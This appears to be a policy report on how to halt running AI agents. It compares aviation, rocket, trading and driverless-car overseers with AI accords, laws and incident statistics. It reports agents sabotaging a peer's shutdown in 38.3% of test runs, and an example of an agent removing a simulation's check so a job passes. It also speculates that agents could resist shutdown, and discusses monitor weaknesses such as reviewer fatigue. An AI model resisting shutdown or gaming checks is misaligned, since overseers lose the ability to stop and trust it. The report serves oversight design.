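In the commitments reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether it works as intended. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. The commitments set no minimum level of access for the auditor, no date for the first audit and no interval between audits.

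The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a company can choose both. The board committee is the Accord's closest link between an audit and a halt. If an auditor reported that a company's monitoring had failed, the committee might decide that suspending some agents was the only adequate remedy. But the companies have not promised to suspend any agents while the committee considers a report, and a committee of directors is unlikely to meet at short notice.

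State legislators have taken several approaches to outside scrutiny. The Decoder groups Illinois SB 315, which Anthropic supported, with the transparency laws of California and New York. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, giving the developers some legal protection. These bodies could also withdraw a certificate, which would end that protection but not stop the model from running. California's AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. A register could help a company's board or a court judge an auditor's independence, but it would not determine what the auditor may see. None of the three bills is documented as giving auditors the power to halt a running system.

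In Congress, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for federal law to require embedded evaluators as well. Such a law could make it harder for a company to end its evaluators' access when they became inconvenient.

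### Whether an evaluator should also be able to halt

Employees may speak more openly to an evaluator who cannot shut down their project. Companies would also be less willing to admit an evaluator who could, and might refuse entirely while access remains voluntary. But employees may still be guarded with an evaluator who lacks that power. Zvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and thinks this may discourage others from talking to evaluators.

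Expertise is a better reason to keep the roles apart. METR's researchers know how to judge evidence about a model, but halting a customer's agent safely also requires knowing what it is in the middle of doing. They would need more staff too. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes:

*168 hours in a week ÷ 40 hours per person = 4.2 people*

Monitoring deployed agents and deciding when to halt them would occupy most of METR's six-person team at Anthropic and leave little time for assessments. An evaluator that had ordered a halt would also later have to assess its own decision.

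A nonprofit that wrongly withdrew a model from thousands of firms could also face liability claims for far more than its annual budget. Without protection from a law or contract, it would probably hesitate to withdraw a model even when it should.

In June 2026, Amodei called for qualified third parties to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and for a government agency to decide whether to block or withdraw those models. According to The Decoder, he compared this to the FAA's inspection of aircraft. Perez would also give both authorities and evaluators a legal right to see the evidence behind a decision to stop. Separating these roles works better for withdrawing a dangerous model than for halting a single run, because an agency that must first receive and understand an evaluator's report will seldom act within minutes.

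Speed is the main argument for combining the roles. The recorded attack on Hugging Face lasted less than 58 hours, so a report published a month later could not have stopped it. An evaluator watching live alerts could have acted that weekend, though the published agreements do not clearly provide for live monitoring. The evaluator would also be free of the commercial pressure on the company's managers, but less so if the company can remove an evaluator for halting agents too often.

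A company could get much of the benefit of letting evaluators halt a run themselves by promising to pause it when they raise an alarm. OpenAI, for example, could treat an evaluator's warning as a severe alert under its 30-minute rule. It could start with internal tests, where a mistaken pause would do little harm, and exclude customers' agents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly promised its evaluators anything like this.

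## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an overseer of AI agents would need

Overseers who can stop a system within seconds nearly always rely on limits, controls or powers arranged in advance. Without these, halts took from several minutes to more than a week.

| Case | Who may halt | What they see | Trigger | Speed | Can the controlled party refuse? | Who bears the cost of a wrongful halt | Restart condition |
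|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline dispatch | Captain or dispatcher before departure; the captain decides in an emergency | Weather, route, condition of the aircraft | Either one's doubt about safety | At once at the gate; minutes in flight | Not at the gate; in flight, only in an emergency | The airline | A new release that both approve |
| Rocket launches | Safety officer or onboard computer | Position and predicted impact point | A crossed limit or lost tracking data | Usually seconds; nearly a minute for Starship | No | The launch company and the cargo's owner | For Starship, safety fixes and a modified FAA licence |
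| Automated trading | Trading firm, broker or exchange | Orders and positions, often in one market only | A price, size or credit limit | Instant for automatic limits; 14 minutes for Citigroup's trader, 45 for Knight's staff | No | Usually the customer, at first | A corrected order, or a new limit from the broker |
| Driverless cars | Remote staff, emergency officials, California's DMV | The car's data, the street, company reports | A fault, an emergency or an imminent hazard | 30 seconds to answer an official; 22 days to suspend Cruise | No, but it can request a hearing on a suspension | The company, and anyone the stopped car blocks | The DMV accepts that the company has dealt with the problem |
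| Deploying firms and model providers | The firm running the agent; the provider of its model | Firm: transcript and records. Provider: text in and out | The firm's own rules; signs of misuse | Seconds with a control outside the agent; up to ten days in Anthropic's espionage case | Not the agent, if the control is outside it; a customer can switch models | The firm or the provider's customer | Whatever the firm or provider decides |
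| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face on its servers; OpenAI over the runs | Hugging Face: the intrusion, not its source. OpenAI: transcripts | Security alerts | Under 58 hours; more than eight days | No | OpenAI, through delayed tests | OpenAI's own judgement |
| US government | Commerce Department; under the bill, Homeland Security | Mainly reports from companies | A jailbreak and foreign access; under the bill, a defined incident | Under five hours from the letter | No; the bill would allow court review afterwards | The provider and its customers | None published in advance |
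| EU, Korean and Vietnamese law | EU: mainly companies. Korea, Vietnam: public agencies too | Mostly what companies report | Danger in normal use; imminent harm; a serious incident | EU authority: up to 15 working days after its evaluation | In Korea, with good cause; in the EU, an authority can then impose a ban | The company, at first | None specified |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | No outsider | Much of what Anthropic's risk staff see; less at OpenAI | None | Reports after weeks or months | Yes | Does not arise | Does not arise |

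The fastest overseers make the simplest checks. A broker's software compares an order with a limit, and a rocket's computer compares an impact point with a line. An airline dispatcher has to make a harder judgement about a snowstorm, but she often has an hour to do it. The heating supplier's overnight job allows neither a simple check nor much time. Wrong addresses accumulate at forty a minute, and only someone who knows which customers are landlords can recognise them. An overseer of such work probably needs a crude automatic rule that pauses the run early and a person who then decides whether the pause was right.

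*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers, using a hospital as the example. A radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report is doing real-time oversight. A designer who notices over many scans that the system is getting worse, and retrains it, is doing systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patients' reports to demand retraining is doing the third kind, enforcing rules and contracts. In this scheme, embedded evaluators mostly do systemic work and European authorities mostly do compliance work. Neither can replace real-time oversight, which for ordinary AI agents usually only the deploying firm is in a position to provide.

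The captain can overrule the dispatcher in an emergency largely because only the captain can land the aircraft. An outsider can pause an AI agent without the agent's help, so there is much less reason to give the agent's operator a similar power to overrule. But an outsider may not know whether the agent is halfway through merging two records, so the firm has to describe the safe stopping points in advance, even if somebody else gives the order to stop.

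The halted party usually bears the loss, whether or not the halt was justified. An outside overseer who bears none of it may order a halt too readily, while an airline or deploying firm that loses money on every interruption may wait too long. Brokers are unusual because they can lose their own money by letting a customer's faulty program run.

### An agent in the captain's seat

An AI agent could not fill the captain's role in a system modelled on airline dispatch, with an overseer as the dispatcher on the ground. A captain can lose his licence, is legally responsible for the safety of the flight and is aboard the aircraft. He also sees things the dispatcher cannot, such as ice forming on the wing. An agent that had to approve its own run would lose nothing by approving a bad one, and its account of its own work would not be independent evidence.

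*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent can make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that shows the physics has gone wrong. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk her career, but the consequences of the agent's choice fall on the people and institutions around it. Because the agent does not bear them, it may make the change even if it predicts that doing so will hide the fault. Engineers can retrain or shut down the model afterwards, but this repair does not deter the original decision.

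Developers might one day give agents a lasting interest in their own reputation or survival. DeBardeleben doubts that this would be safer, because such an agent could have a reason to hide its defects or resist shutdown. He does not claim that people do the work more reliably than agents.

Some of the arrangement could still work with a human operator in the captain's place. Before a run, the operator and the overseer could both be required to approve a written release stating the task, the agent's permissions and the conditions for ending the run. Either could then stop the run, and each would have to tell the other about anything that affected its safety. The release could also lapse after a long interruption, as a dispatcher's authorization does when an aircraft stays on the ground too long.

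Unlike a captain, a person who starts an AI agent does not share the danger and often isn't present while it runs. The employee who starts the address job at ten in the evening goes home, where nothing the agent does can hurt her. She can still be responsible for approving the release, but she can't provide a second judgment on what happens at one in the morning unless somebody wakes her.

If the deploying firm is the captain, it remains legally responsible, and liability gives it a reason to prevent harm. DeBardeleben points out that liability affects the agent only through the firm's earlier choices, such as which permissions to grant. A firm that makes no such choices will learn about its liability after the damage. A deploying firm also depends more on its supplier than an airline does. Perez notes that airlines do not build their aircraft but have their own engineers and flight data,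 and an outside body investigates accidents. Firms that buy access to a model cannot inspect it, so they depend on the provider to explain why it failed.

The captain's emergency exception should shrink accordingly. An operator who wants to continue over the overseer's objection should have to show that stopping would be more dangerous, which might be true of an agent controlling a city's water pumps but hardly ever of one correcting addresses. DeBardeleben's own proposal keeps the most useful part of requiring two signatures, which is that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it.

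### What stopped AI systems in reported incidents

Perez studied who has stopped AI systems, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He examined 1,400 incidents and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of those (80%), nothing stopped the system. He did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, so he recorded no stop for a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla running on Autopilot, although a federal investigation followed.

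| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider's cut-off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| **Total** | **241** |

The largest group of stops includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day after it produced racist messages. Agencies and courts together account for 99 of the stops, or 41%. Public authorities can evidently halt AI systems, though many of their orders concerned products or programmes that had been running for months, rather than activity over a single night.

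Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judged that a stop had been available but unused in 340. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, with legal authority missing in 506 and technology in 126. For agentic systems, legal authority was missing in only five incidents and technology in 30, so a new legal power to halt these systems would achieve little without a duty to build the technology to do it.

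That conclusion is plausible, but the agentic figures support it only weakly. Of the 30 cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents, the kind that might edit a firm's records. Someone or something stopped the system in 32% of all 120 agentic incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. It may also be easier to take a car off the road than to remove a faked video from the internet.

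The database contains only reported incidents, and an agent stopped in time is rarely reported, so the 80% figure does not measure the chance that a faulty agent will keep running. Half the incidents date from 2024 or later, and most involve harms such as deepfakes, where there may be no ongoing run to stop.

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the first coding of the incidents. In about 80% of incidents they agreed on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% did they agree on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perez notes that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He resolved disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance, and decided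 the disputed agentic and physical cases himself.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least certain of the main results, because Perez has no agreement figure for it. He also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen such content beforehand. Giving more weight to that technical problem would move many of the 506 cases to the missing-technology category. The large share of incidents without a stop is more robust, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise it to about 86%.

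### Requirements for a working arrangement

Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the control to change it. The nine cases suggest what she would need in practice.

An overseer must be able to see what happens during a run without relying on the party she is watching. California's DMV learned about the Cruise taxi's second movement from another agency because the company held the best recording. An overseer of an AI agent needs a live log that neither the agent nor its operator can alter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says a person in the loop is useful only if she can "independently see into the loop", so a summary written by the agent is not enough. Even a complete log is not enough if she lacks the list that shows which of the supplier's customers are landlords.

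An overseer must also be able to close every route by which the agent acts. PocketOS's agent found a token that worked directly with the cloud host, and OpenAI's agents shared messages through an internal service. Perez treats that service as another place to interrupt a group of agents, one that no existing law covers. The overseer therefore needs an inventory of credentials, machines, running copies and channels between agents.

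When several companies control these routes, they may not keep cooperating voluntarily. From 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together voluntarily to contain the Conficker computer worm. One participant later said that the group could not force its members to do anything, "because they'd quit". Perez proposes binding every necessary party to an interruption plan before deployment.

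Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the fault, so the triggers for halting an agent need to be set in advance. Useful triggers might be a lost monitoring feed, an unexpected connection to another company or more than 50 changes to one type of record. A firm can also make the agent stop by default. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop unless somebody keeps renewing their authorization, and a firm could require the same renewal for an agent's credential. A run would then end whenever its overseer didn't renew the credential, whether she had seen a problem or fallen asleep.

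Once a trigger occurs, the overseer must be able to act without the operator's consent, as a range safety officer can. The overseer's power should normally cover one run or one set of credentials, not the whole model. A public authority needs narrower grounds for halting an agent, and prompt outside review, since officials can misuse this power. In either case, the system must verify that the order is genuine, and the agent must not be able to choose whether to obey it.

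The arrangement also needs enough staff for its worst hour, which Waymo did not have during the San Francisco power cut.

Every halt also has to end in a safe state, and the Cruise taxi left one when it pulled over. The deploying firm can make a safe state easier to reach by delaying irreversible effects. Perez suggests holding transfers before settlement, keeping deleted data recoverable and delaying the release of messages, except where the delay is itself dangerous. He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as triaging patients or authorizing payments.

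Outsiders need to hear about a problem while they can still act on it. OpenAI discovered its agents' access to a Medicare portal at least ten days before it told the Australian government. Each deployment should have a contact that outsiders can reach at any hour and a deadline for sending them a first notice, even an incomplete one.

People will hesitate to halt anything if they expect punishment for an honest mistake. Rocket Lab set a good example by praising the officers who wrongly ended Electron's first flight. Railway law offers a possible standard, since Perez notes that using a train's emergency system is an offence only without reasonable cause. An overseer of AI agents could have the same protection, with a contract that makes the deploying firm bear the cost of any reasonable halt. The firm would then know the cost beforehand and could insure against it.

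That protection should come with a review by somebody who did not order the halt, because a false alarm whose cause isn't found will stop the next run too. The investigation of Electron's flight, for example, traced the halt to a single setting. An overseer who repeatedly orders halts without reasonable cause should lose the job, but the firm under oversight should not make that decision.

A restart needs independent approval, which nobody required when OpenAI resumed its tests in July. For the heating supplier, someone other than the agent's operator should confirm the repairs and check that a small test batch that includes landlords produced correct results.

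Finally, the people involved have to practise. In February 2026, a man fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. Riders had the means, the authority and the evidence to stop the escalator, but they passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Range safety officers rehearse on simulators partly so that they will act in a real emergency. A firm could run an unannounced drill at two in the morning on a copy of its data. It could time each step from the alarm to the revoked credential, then check whether any edits continued.

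### A hundred false alarms a day

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose a firm has 10,000 agent runs a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

*real alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9*

*false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100*

*review time = 109 alarms × 10 minutes ≈ 18 hours*

Only one alarm in 12 is real, and one harmful run a day escapes notice. One reviewer on duty around the clock could handle 18 hours of work in a day, but alarms do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, she is busy 75.6% of the time, and standard queueing theory gives the average wait before she opens an alarm:

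*(0.756 × 10 minutes) ÷ (2 × 0.244) ≈ 15 minutes*

With the ten minutes of review added to the wait, an agent making forty wrong edits a minute would make about 1,000 more before the reviewer stopped it. A second reviewer on duty would cut the average wait to about a minute, but the agent would still make 400 wrong edits during the review.

The firm could instead pause every flagged run until somebody has checked it. That limits the damage, but with one reviewer it also interrupts about 100 runs a day that had nothing wrong with them, for roughly 25 minutes each. The pauses are well worth it for address corrections, but if an agent is booking emergency boiler repairs on a January night, the firm might prefer to keep the run going and pay for a second reviewer.

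A less sensitive monitor may be safer. If the firm adjusts it to catch only 70% of harmful runs and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others, it raises about 17 alarms a day, seven of them real, which take less than three hours to review. A reviewer who gives these alarms her full attention may stop all seven harmful runs, whereas she would stop only six if she faced 109 alarms, grew careless and dismissed a third of the real ones.

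### Tired people and machines that make the same mistakes

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the same effect with two systems that ask a person to approve an agent's actions. The reviewer reads each request carefully when the system asks five times, but when the other system asks hundreds of times, the reviewer is ready to approve a malicious request after three hundred harmless ones. The example supports treating human attention as a limited resource, although a firm would have to measure how quickly a particular reviewer tires.

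The decline can be hard to notice because it can happen long before anything visibly fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who come to trust automated results too much, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to find mistakes. Attackers may also exploit this decline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. It adds that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, regard approval fatigue as a core weakness.

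These findings count more against asking users to approve every action than against outside oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the person using an agent has to pursue her own goal and check the agent's work at the same time. A separate overseer has no task of her own to finish and can concentrate on checking. She will still tire, so a firm could mix a few staged alarms into her day and rotate her out when she starts missing them.

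Automated overseers do not get tired, but they may share blind spots. Suppose a second monitor reviews the 109 alarms, keeps 90% of the real ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. People then have only about 18 alarms to check, eight of them real. This works only if the two monitors' errors are independent. If the second makes the same mistakes as the first, it will confirm all 100 false alarms and save no time. If it overlooks the same kind of harm that the first tends to miss, running it on every unflagged run won't find the harmful run that the first missed.

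In his study, Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which Claude and Codex had agreed and changed the coding in five. He had chosen difficult cases, so the error rate does not apply to the rest, but the changes show that models from rival companies can agree on a wrong answer. Using a different kind of evidence probably helps more than adding another model. For example, a simple program that compares each new address with the supplier's list of landlords would catch the overnight error, however plausible the edit looked to a language model.

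### Agents that interfere with a halt

Researchers from Stuttgart and Oxford tested whether agents would interfere when somebody tried to shut down another agent in their group. The study is apparently *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (September 2026). According to the German trade site etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers tested 17 models and told the agents only to explore their environment. The agents had no task that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing.

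Agents sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), which names Thilo Hagendorff as the Stuttgart team's leader, reports this as 38% of agents sabotaging their own shutdown. According to etailment's fuller account, agents sabotaged a partner's shutdown in 38% of runs.

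An explicit ban reduced the rate of interference but did not eliminate it. Giving the agents a task unrelated to the shutdown almost eliminated it, so the 38.3% is a poor estimate for an agent busy correcting addresses. The rate rose again when the task itself triggered the shutdown, which is closer to the situation of an agent supervising others. A firm that lets one agent oversee another should therefore keep the power to halt in conventional software that neither agent can change. The heating supplier's gateway would meet that condition, because it can block the next edit whatever the agents do.
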